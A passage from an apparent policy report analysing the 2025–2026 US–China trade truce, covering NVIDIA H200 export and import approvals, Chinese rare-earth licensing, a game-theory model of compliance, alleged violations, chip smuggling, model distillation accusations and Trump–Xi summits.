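Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. In January 2026, the week BIS opened case-by-case review, Chinese customs officials told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to Reuters. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless they had to. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that China had conditionally approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s in total by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, was still working out the conditions, and the chips did not arrive.

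In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited quantities of NVIDIA's H200 chips for training AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the following weeks, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Lenovo and other NVIDIA partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, subject to NDRC approval, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

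Beijing has relied on instructions to companies and customs agents, and outsiders know about these instructions mostly from unnamed sources. NVIDIA can read BIS's performance limits before it designs a chip, but it has no comparable Chinese text specifying how many H200s a buyer may import or how long an approval will last.

### Hong Kong and the conflicting conditions

The two governments also disagree about where the chips should be. BIS's January rule covers only chips for users in China or Macau, but Beijing wants most of them to stay outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which the company must keep outside the mainland. That is more than the 75,000 NVIDIA chips each that BIS's May records show for Tencent and ByteDance. BIS may have raised the limit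 since then, or the newer figure may be approximate.

Hong Kong offers a way to satisfy both governments. BIS counts it as part of China, but the mainland treats it as a separate customs territory, so a chip sent to a Hong Kong data centre is an export to China under American rules even though it never enters the mainland. According to now Finance, Chinese regulators told companies they could send their H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. A company would still need to confirm that its BIS licence covered the Hong Kong site.

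Hong Kong cannot power the H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, and the news outlet now Finance also mentions a shortage of data centres. NVIDIA's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong in November would fill 75,000 such servers and need about 765 megawatts before cooling. That is around three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

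American officials should find it relatively easy to verify chips in storage, since they could compare serial numbers on crates with export papers. They lose that advantage as the chips leave storage. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. A chip that left the United States with a valid licence could therefore enter the mainland in breach of Chinese import restrictions. If the licence did not cover the intermediary, the same journey could also break American law.

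### How many H200s arrived

Reports of H200 deliveries range from almost none to tens of thousands, mainly because they cover different dates and places.

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | "Very few" | US exports to the mainland and Hong Kong |
| August | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Chips those companies had received |
| Early November | About 10,000 each for several internet companies | Chips those companies had received |
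| Early November | About 600,000 | Chips in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland |
| Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | NVIDIA's sales of licensed Hopper products to China |

The July figure comes from Kessler's testimony to Congress, where he also called the quantity "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found negligible deliveries that month, although BIS had licensed more buyers. The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came later, so they don't conflict with either account.

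If "several" companies means three to seven, and each received 10,000 H200s, as one of Reuters' sources said, they had received roughly 30,000 to 70,000 in total by early November. The estimate is weak because the 10,000 figure comes from a single source and the total leaves out chips that arrived through intermediaries. Tens of thousands is still the most plausible order of magnitude for the mainland.

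NVIDIA's revenue suggests a somewhat higher number, since $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each. Some of those may belong to Chinese customers but remain in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's account of NVIDIA's results does not break the revenue down by chip destination. In August, NVIDIA had forecast $108 billion in revenue for the quarter, assuming that none would come from data-centre computing products for China.

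The stock in Hong Kong is harder to explain. Kessler's "very few" included Hong Kong, so if both accounts are right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips there must have arrived in less than four months. That is possible, because sources told the Financial Times in August that NVIDIA already held about 500,000 H200s, mostly reserved for Chinese customers.

### Why Beijing holds the chips back

Support for domestic chipmakers best explains the pattern of approvals. Officials allowed limited purchases for training, where Chinese chips lag furthest behind, but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). This gives Chinese AI developers some of the hardware they most need while preserving a market for companies such as Huawei. The Financial Times' sources also said the reason for keeping H200s outside the mainland was to support domestic chipmakers.

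Demand for H200s in China is strong despite Beijing's import restrictions. A server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Beijing is therefore raising costs for its own AI companies. High prices also reward smugglers, so China's import restrictions could make American export controls harder to enforce.

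One large order complicates this account. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion, AsiaOne reports. The cards are weak enough to export under US rules. If Chinese customs let all of them in, the cards could take much of the inference market that Beijing supposedly wants for Chinese chips. But the order doesn't guarantee that customs will admit them. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying a similar NVIDIA product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

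China's security concern may be sincere, even though the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A government has good reason to worry about foreign chips in sensitive systems if foreign lawmakers want those chips to report their location. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, an order consistent with that worry. Security explains the quotas for private companies less well, because a flaw that made 100,000 H200s dangerous to Tencent would also be present in the first 10,000.

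The evidence that Beijing is using import approvals as a bargaining tool is mostly timing. It questioned NVIDIA soon after Washington reopened H20 sales, and blocked the H200 in the week of the new American rule. But Beijing may simply have been reacting to each chip becoming available. It does have leverage, because NVIDIA wants the sales and the US government collects 25 per cent on chips bound for China. However, neither government's summary of the truce mentions a Chinese promise to buy AI chips in return for an American concession.

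### How rare-earth licensing works

China has more influence over rare earths, because it refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. Its April 2025 licensing requirement covers seven of the elements and some magnets. A neodymium magnet needs a licence only if it contains dysprosium or terbium, which manufacturers add to keep it strong at high temperatures. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a magnet whether it contains either element.

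The Chinese exporter applies to MOFCOM, and much of the evidence comes from its foreign customer. The application includes the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents identifying the end user and the intended use. The end user promises not to change that use or pass the goods to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission. If the exporter learns that the end user may have broken this promise, it must tell MOFCOM.

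In practice, MOFCOM has asked for more. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that companies had to provide production details and confidential customer lists, and sometimes photographs of their products and factories. Some of this information helps establish end use. If a motor manufacturer says it needs two tonnes of magnets a year for electric cars, officials can check whether its output would use that much. But the Chinese government also learns from these documents which foreign companies depend on which parts, and how quickly a shortage would hurt them.

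Once MOFCOM accepts an application, it has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. The limit does not apply to cases important enough to go to the State Council, China's cabinet. Because the period starts only at acceptance, officials who keep asking for missing documents can delay a shipment without missing the deadline. A factory with four weeks of magnets in stock could have to stop work even if MOFCOM decided on time.

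### The expansion of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM announced controls on five more rare earths and on related equipment and technology. It also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad. A company in Germany, for example, would have needed China's permission to export magnets to the United States if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The American threshold for controlled parts in foreign-made goods is usually 25 per cent, although some of the strictest chip rules have no minimum.

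MOFCOM planned to refuse most licences for foreign military users. It would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below (a category that includes NVIDIA's AI chips), for advanced memory, or for AI research with potential military uses. This would have given China influence over the supply chain that Washington controls through its foreign direct product rules.

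Compliance would have been difficult to check because dysprosium from China is chemically the same as dysprosium from Australia, so a magnet maker would have had to know where its suppliers bought their oxides. MOFCOM planned to have companies send compliance notices down the supply chain, which would have left most of the checking to private firms. Beijing suspended the rule on foreign-made goods under the truce before its planned start date of 1 December 2025, so nobody has seen how MOFCOM would enforce it.

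### Judging whether a delay is deliberate

China publishes monthly export figures by weight and destination, which give foreign governments their best regular evidence. Magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May 2025, down 74 per cent from a year earlier, then recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June and 6,146 tonnes in August. The April controls clearly disrupted trade, but a new system flooded with applications and introduced without a transition period could have caused a similar fall.

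China's rare earth magnet shipments to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, almost eightfold, while its total magnet exports rose about two and a half times. American and Chinese negotiators had discussed rare earths in London in early June. The larger increase for the United States suggests that MOFCOM gave American orders priority after the talks, although May shipments were so low that a few large delayed shipments could account for much of the rise. The figures also include magnets that need no licence.

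Industry groups can track how many licence applications are still pending, which customs figures don't show. In early June 2025, CLEPA, which represents European car-parts makers, said that Chinese authorities had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of applications exporters had filed since April. It also complained of refusals on procedural grounds and of requirements that varied between provinces. The provincial differences look more like poor administration than a plan to hurt a particular country. That September, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said that most of the more than 140 applications it had raised with MOFCOM were still unresolved. Such surveys probably overstate the problem, since companies that receive licences promptly have little reason to report them.

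A stronger test would compare similar applications. If a German and an American carmaker ordered the same magnet from the same Chinese factory in the same week, and only the American one waited four months, backlog would be a poor explanation for the delay. Companies have the dates needed, and a trade association could pool them without naming its members. Defence suppliers would need a separate comparison, because MOFCOM openly treats military users more strictly.

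General licences could reduce the problem because they give officials fewer chances to delay a shipment. An ordinary licence covers one end user for up to a year, whereas a general licence can cover repeated shipments to one or more approved users for up to three years. MOFCOM began granting general licences to some magnet exporters in December 2025. The number of these licences and the customers they cover would be a useful measure of compliance with the promise the White House announced in 2025, but China's published trade figures include neither.

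### Verification and pressure compared

| | American licences for AI chips | Chinese licences for rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must trace | A chip with a serial number | Material that a manufacturer may melt, blend or build into a product |
| Main evidence of end use | Exporter's certifications and buyer's customer checks | End-user documents, contracts and production details |
| Checks abroad | Visits, which in China need MOFCOM's cooperation | No public programme of comparable visits |
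| What the public can see | The rules, and licence records that Congress released | The rules and monthly export figures |
| When a refusal starts to hurt | Over months, as a developer runs short of computing power | Within weeks, if a factory runs out of stock |

Both systems rely on statements from foreign buyers whom the licensing government has little power to inspect. The American system has a better chance of catching a false statement, because an officer can look for a particular H200 years after its export, while a kilogram of dysprosium might go into thousands of magnets in several countries. MOFCOM can still notice when a buyer's orders are too large for its stated business and refuse the next licence.

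Rare earths are the stronger means of pressure, because a small quantity of cheap material can stop production of much more expensive goods. American chip controls also hurt China, as the price of H200 servers there shows. But Washington gains little leverage over Beijing by offering a chip that Beijing keeps out. The newer Blackwell chips would be a more valuable concession, but selling them would do more to undermine the purpose of the American controls.

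Both governments weaken their leverage when they use it, because chip restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop substitutes and rare-earth shortages encourage other countries to build mines and magnet factories. New rare-earth suppliers will take years to replace China's refining capacity, which gives Beijing time to use its advantage.

### China's legal objections

China argues that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry, and that US rules for foreign-made chips are "long-arm jurisdiction" over other countries' trade. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the chip controls discriminate against it and break a general ban on export restrictions other than taxes and duties. The United States replied that the controls protect its national security and that the WTO has no authority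 to judge such questions.

WTO rules let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review whether those circumstances existed. The United States rejects that view. It would probably find controls on civilian AI harder to justify than controls on military equipment, so China has a better argument than it had in 2022, because the purpose of the chip controls has widened. Even if China won, little might change, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked judges since 2019 and the United States could block the ruling by appealing.

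China's rare-earth controls complicate its objections to the American chip rules. In 2014 it lost a WTO case over earlier rare-earth export quotas, which it had defended partly as a conservation measure. It now justifies its export licences on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and says they do not target any country. If a WTO panel read the security exception narrowly enough to rule against the American chip rules, other governments could use the same reasoning against China's licences. China's October 2025 rule on foreign-made magnets also claimed authority outside its borders, which Beijing criticises American law for doing.

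The legal dispute can leave individual companies at risk of breaking one country's law by obeying the other's. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out or assist with foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets the injured party sue. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, MOFCOM said that anyone who helped enforce the American measures could be breaking that law. An H200 buyer such as Tencent could face a similar problem, because its American licence requires it to keep companies on the Entity List from using the chips remotely. If it turned away a listed Chinese company for that reason, the company could ask a Chinese court to treat the refusal as help with an unlawful foreign sanction.

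## How alleged violations have affected the truce

No court can enforce the truce, so each government keeps its promises only while it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking them. Each also has to judge the other's compliance, often on poor evidence. In a simple game theory model, compliance depends heavily on detection, but the model only partly fits the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

### When cheating pays

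Suppose a government gains g by cheating once. The other government detects the breach with probability p and then ends the truce, which costs the cheater L in every later period. The cheater values each period at a fraction d of the one before. Its expected loss is p × L × (d + d² + d³ + …), and the series in brackets adds up to d / (1 − d). Cheating therefore does not pay if

g ≤ p × L × d / (1 − d)

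Suppose, purely for illustration, that g = 10, L = 3 and d = 0.8. The future losses are then worth 3 × 4 = 12 today, so the probability of detection, p, must be at least 10/12, or about 0.83, to deter cheating. A government that values the next period at half the present one (d = 0.5) values the same losses at only 3, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. With these gains and losses, no detection rate is high enough to deter cheating once d falls below about 0.77.

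A short truce has the same effect as impatience, because a government that cheats has less to lose if the truce may lapse anyway. If the truce has a one in ten chance of lapsing each period whatever the two governments do, the discount factor d effectively falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The future losses from cheating are then about 7.7, less than the gain of 10. By extending the truce for only two months, the governments may have weakened the incentive to comply more than better inspections could strengthen it.

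The model also assumes that a government punishes every breach it detects. Anyone can read a new export rule in the Federal Register, but the other government still has to decide whether the rule breaks a promise and whether to retaliate. If it retaliates only half the time, the expected loss falls from 12 to 6, and a government that wants the rule will publish it.

### Punishing a side that has not cheated

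*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member secretly sold too much, or only that demand was weak. The members agree to respond to any price below a certain level with a price war of fixed length. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand falls. The members must carry them out because ignoring every low price would encourage cheating.

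Washington has a similar problem with rare-earth magnets. Suppose it treated any month of low shipments as a breach, and weak orders alone caused such a month one time in ten. Even if MOFCOM handled every licence application honestly, Washington would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for two bad months in a row would cut that chance to about 10 per cent, but a real slowdown would then hurt American factories for another month before Washington called it a breach.

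In August 2026, China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States, 20 per cent less than in July and 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). MOFCOM may have slowed its licensing, or American buyers may have stocked up in July. The August total was still about eleven times the 46 tonnes shipped in May 2025. Bessent announced the truce's extension the day after the report appeared, so Washington did not treat one weak month as a reason to end the truce.

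### From Geneva to London, May to July 2025

The first serious test came five months before Busan, over a joint statement that the two governments published in Geneva on 12 May 2025. They cut tariffs for 90 days, from 145 to 30 per cent on Chinese goods and from 125 to 10 per cent on American ones. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken "against the United States" since 2 April. Washington expected rare earth exports to resume, but China's April licensing requirement covered exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not a measure against the United States.

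| Date in 2025 | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | United States | BIS announces that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls, then softens the wording |
| 19 May | China | MOFCOM accuses Washington of undermining the Geneva consensus |
| Late May | United States | Restricts exports of chip-design software, jet-engine technology and ethane |
| 30 May | United States | Trump declares that China has "totally violated" the agreement |
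| 2 June | China | MOFCOM rejects the charge and lists the chip guidance, the software restrictions and cancelled student visas as American breaches |
| 5 June | Both | Trump and Xi speak by telephone |
| 10 June | Both | Negotiators agree on a framework in London |
| Early July | United States | Lifts the restrictions on software, engines and ethane |

China's complaint concerned a public document, while the American complaint relied mostly on companies' accounts of their licence applications. Chinese customs did not publish May's magnet figures until ten days after the London talks, so the American side could not rely on them earlier. The figures confirmed a severe shortage but did not show the motive behind it.

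The two governments repaired the truce about a month after Trump accused China of violating it. China agreed to process applications to export rare earths, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would lift its restrictions as the minerals arrived. BIS kept its guidance on Huawei's chips, and the two governments left that dispute unresolved.

Neither government ended the Geneva agreement, which is the response to a breach in the model. Washington imposed restrictions of its own and lifted them within weeks as part of a trade for Chinese licences. Temporary punishment like this is a weaker deterrent than ending the agreement. With the illustrative numbers, a two-period punishment reduces the cheater's payoff by at most 3 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 4.3, which would prevent a small breach but not one worth 10. Because American negotiators obtained the licences partly by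 lifting these new restrictions, governments also have a reason to create restrictions that they can trade away later.

### The escalation before Busan

The next dispute began on 29 September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, when BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. On 9 October, MOFCOM announced its controls on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. The next day, Trump threatened to impose an extra 100 per cent tariff and export controls on "critical software" from 1 November, and wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. Negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi confirmed them in Busan on 30 October. China suspended its new controls on 7 November, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November.

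Both governments had published their measures, so the dispute was about whether those measures broke a promise, which inspectors could not have settled. The Geneva statement contained no American commitment on export controls, and BIS could present the Affiliates Rule as closing a gap that let listed firms buy through subsidiaries. MOFCOM argued that a series of American restrictions in the weeks after the Madrid talks had damaged the atmosphere for negotiations. Washington considered China's response far out of proportion because it affected magnet makers in countries that were not involved in the dispute.

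China's controls were so detailed that officials had probably drafted much of the text before 29 September. If so, the Affiliates Rule gave Beijing an occasion to announce the controls but was not the main reason for them, and Beijing may have wanted something to trade at the coming summit. BIS's motives are no easier to establish, since it could have sincerely believed its rule was overdue and also welcomed the leverage in negotiations.

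Both sides adopted new measures even though the other was certain to detect them. Each may have expected the other to bargain rather than walk away, and both did bargain. Trump's threatened tariff never took effect. The deal that restored the truce covered only the most recent measures, so the older American chip limits and the April rare-earth licence requirements stayed in place.

### Complaints without a rupture in 2026

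American complaints about rare earths continued after Busan. In July 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the Senate that the US was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). According to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*, Trump and Xi made no headway on the problem in September, although the shortages were disrupting military and commercial supply chains.

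On 6 November, Greer and Bessent told Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in a call that Beijing had to carry out its promises on minerals and farm goods. Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as asking it to do so "fully and immediately". The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. Beijing still extended its side of the truce three days later, AsiaOne reported, and Washington prolonged the suspension of the Affiliates Rule the same day.

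The day before the call, MOFCOM did make one purchase conditional, saying China was open to buying more American farm goods only if both sides carried out the tariff cuts they had discussed in September. Refusing to buy soybeans or beef is a much milder sanction than blocking magnet exports, because American farmers would lose sales but no factory would have to close.

China retaliated more openly in August 2026, and over something other than chips. MOFCOM complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, had repeatedly restricted Chinese companies since Busan. The FCC's measures covered telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, home routers and submarine cables, and it had recently curbed imports of advanced robots and power inverters. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes China's answer:

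- MOFCOM barred six American entities from dealings with Chinese organisations and people, officially because they had supported US sanctions over Xinjiang.
- It began reviewing every export of drones, key drone parts and related technology to the United States case by case.
- The authorities opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
- China's certification regulator suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification agencies.

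MOFCOM called these steps "overall restrained" and said they reflected a wish to keep trade relations stable. That description is fair in one respect, because all four steps lay outside the measures China had suspended under the truce. Beijing could therefore punish Washington without breaking its Busan promises. The FCC's restrictions were outside the truce in the same sense. Neither side announced a remedy, but they extended the truce seven weeks later.

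### Smuggling and copied models

Evidence of chip smuggling grew much stronger in 2026, through the Super Micro case and the servers in Shanghai that Gigabyte traced to a Malaysian customer. The United States responded with criminal charges and, on 23 November, added Megaspeed to the Entity List, but it did not raise tariffs or withdraw any truce commitment. China did not withdraw any commitment over the listing either, and the next day it extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports.

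American companies and officials also accused Chinese developers of copying AI models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". About three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to seek "strategic stability".

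Evidence of distillation is harder to share than a chip's serial number. Anthropic can see in its logs which accounts sent which questions, how they paid and whether they behaved alike, but outsiders cannot check those logs. Comparing the models proves little, because developers everywhere train on web pages that already contain text written by other companies' models. An American developer can close the accounts it catches but cannot take back the answers they have already received.

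China did not promise in the truce to stop smuggling or distillation, so neither accusation gave the two governments a breach to resolve. Both governments also left AI models out of their summaries of the truce. Washington could still have made action on either issue a condition of the extension in September, but it publicly pressed China on minerals and farm goods instead.

### Beijing's response to the November 2026 chip rule

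The licence requirements that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 for Southeast Asia, Brazil and large-scale chip rentals challenged the truce more directly. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account of an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. If that bargain exists, the November rule may well have broken it. But BIS described the rule as closing gaps in old restrictions, and nobody outside the talks can say whether the bargain forbade that too.

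American officials were preparing for a Chinese response when the rule came out, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and foreign ministry both responded the next day. MOFCOM said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and that the rule departed from what the two heads of state had agreed, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised "necessary steps" without naming any.

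Beijing could easily have retaliated. Its suspension of the near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to end on 27 November, so, as Stan noted, it could have restored the ban by doing nothing. Instead, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension is better evidence of restraint than silence would have been, because MOFCOM had to act to keep the ban suspended.

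China imposed its ban on critical mineral exports to the United States in December 2024 to retaliate against President Biden's expansion of chip controls, according to Now Finance's *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期* (2026). Beijing nevertheless extended the suspension of that ban eight days after a new chip rule. It kept a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In the same article, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

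Beijing had also responded only with criticism in June 2026, after BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips. MOFCOM's spokeswoman urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" but named no countermeasure, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The table compares these reactions with earlier ones.

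| US measure | Beijing's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| New controls on chips and memory, 2 December 2024 | Near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 day |
| Guidance on Huawei chips, 13 May 2025 | Protest, then a warning that companies enforcing it could break Chinese law | 6 to 8 days |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Wide new controls on rare earths | 10 days |
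| Guidance on foreign subsidiaries, 31 May 2026 | Protest | 4 days |
| Rule on chip rentals and five countries, 16 November 2026 | Protest and a conditional threat | 1 day |

Five cases are too few to prove that the truce has made Beijing more tolerant. The measures also differ in severity. The May 2026 guidance restated a requirement that BIS said had never lapsed, whereas the Affiliates Rule restricted many companies that had been free to buy.

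Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS applies the November rule. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027, more than five weeks after the truce expires, so Beijing must decide about the truce before it knows how much rented computing power its companies will lose. If BIS grants most of the licences, Beijing can say that Washington did not "insist".

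By early December, Beijing had not publicly tied any countermeasure to the rule. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test the relationship further.

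### Why government measures cause more strain

New government measures have strained relations far more than private smuggling has. The Affiliates Rule and China's rare-earth controls brought the two countries close to a 100 per cent tariff within a fortnight. The smuggling cases, some involving hundreds of millions of dollars, led to nothing comparable. Consistent with this, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the focus of trade tensions had moved from tariffs to export controls on both sides.

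Part of the reason is that responsibility is easier to establish for a rule than for a diverted shipment. Beijing knows who decided on a rule that BIS publishes, but if a broker in Malaysia forwards servers to Shanghai, Washington would have to show that Chinese officials ordered or knowingly allowed the shipment before calling it a breach by China. The American court cases have been about companies and individuals.

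The two kinds of violation, smuggling and new export rules, also hurt different parties. Smuggling undermines American policy but helps Chinese buyers, so Beijing has no grievance and little reason to investigate. Washington can act alone by charging an American defendant or cutting off a reseller. A new export rule can affect a whole industry on the day it takes effect, and the companies it hurts can only ask their own government to retaliate.

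Governments can also bargain with a regulation. BIS can suspend the Affiliates Rule on an agreed date if China suspends one of its own rules in exchange, and each side can confirm this by reading the other's official notices. MOFCOM could not offer to suspend smuggling by people it may not know about. Official measures are therefore easier to reverse than private violations, but also more tempting to introduce before a negotiation.

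The comparison is imperfect because private smuggling can lead to government measures. BIS justified its new licence requirement for five countries by citing their risk of diversion, and the Megaspeed affair had convinced many in Washington that the old rules were failing. Smuggling thus contributed to the rule that drew MOFCOM's threat. It also contributed to the chip measures in the annual defence bill, which gained support after Jensen Huang's Senate testimony. A statutory restriction would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, because Trump could not simply suspend it after a meeting with Xi.

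Public events may also give a misleading picture. New rules always become public, but American officials could have raised smuggling with Beijing in private and obtained something in return without either government having to announce it.

### Mutual dependence as a rival explanation

The truce's survival may have little to do with compliance. The two governments may keep it because each needs what the other sells, in which case they would go on extending it despite a good deal of cheating. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, notes that the Busan deal capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent after the trade war had briefly pushed them into triple digits. Returning to those higher tariffs would be expensive for both countries.

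Rare earths are the clearest example. In May 2025, Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. The International Energy Agency has warned that Chinese export controls on rare earths could put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk, according to *US Presses China on Rare Earths Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That figure is the total value of goods that depend on the minerals. Actual losses could be smaller, since many factories hold stocks or could find substitutes. This dependence helps explain why Washington complained about slow shipments in July, September and November 2026 but still extended the truce.

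Dependence also makes the punishment in the model less believable. In the illustrative example, the truce is worth 12 to the cheater from the next period on. Suppose it is worth the same to the victim, and the victim loses 5 from the breach. By ending the truce, the victim would give up 12 to punish a loss of 5, and the cheater knows this. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines the general problem that a threat deters less if both parties would rather make a new deal than carry it out. In both 2025 disputes, the governments made a new deal within weeks.

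A government can partly avoid this problem by choosing a penalty that does it little harm. China's drone controls and printer review in August 2026 are examples, as is its refusal to buy more farm goods until tariffs fall. Such penalties let each side object to the other's conduct without putting the larger trade at risk, but they may be too small to stop a measure the other government really wants.

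But dependence cannot be the whole explanation. In April 2025 China already dominated rare-earth refining and American factories needed its magnets, yet the two governments raised tariffs above 100 per cent. They seem to have learned how much a rupture would hurt only by coming close to one. Past conduct also affects what each side is willing to offer. Bessent told He Lifeng in November that further progress depended on "concrete results", and the tariff cuts the two sides discussed in September remained unfinished.

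Mutual dependence therefore explains the truce's survival better than compliance does. Compliance mainly affects how much each government gains from the truce. If the United States found other magnet suppliers, it could let the truce end over shipment shortfalls that it tolerates today, even if MOFCOM's conduct had not changed.

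## How summits change what each side enforces

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Analysts expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of the three meetings changed the chip limits, but the meetings seem to have affected when American officials published new controls, and whether they published some at all.

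A summit can influence enforcement in four ways. Setting a date makes new controls riskier to impose before the meeting, because they could spoil it. Leaders want results to announce, so they favour aircraft orders over promises that are hard to check. A leader who has personally praised a deal finds it harder to admit that the other side broke it. And if the leaders will soon meet again, each government has a reason to put off retaliating.

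### What the leaders said about chips

After the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Many observers had expected chips to be a priority, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had joined Trump's delegation at the last minute, in Alaska. Trump spoke of cooperation on AI safety standards, and China announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. Neither side signed anything on AI, as Stan notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

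In Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Board of Trade, which deals only with non-sensitive goods, began work that week. ChinaTechNews reported that the truce extension left technology restrictions for the next round of talks.

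In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed tariff cuts worth roughly $60 billion, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The $60 billion figure probably comes from the September plan, which covered about $30 billion of each country's goods. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, describes China's official summary of the meeting, which promised an action plan for "strategic stability" but mentioned neither chip controls nor the truce.

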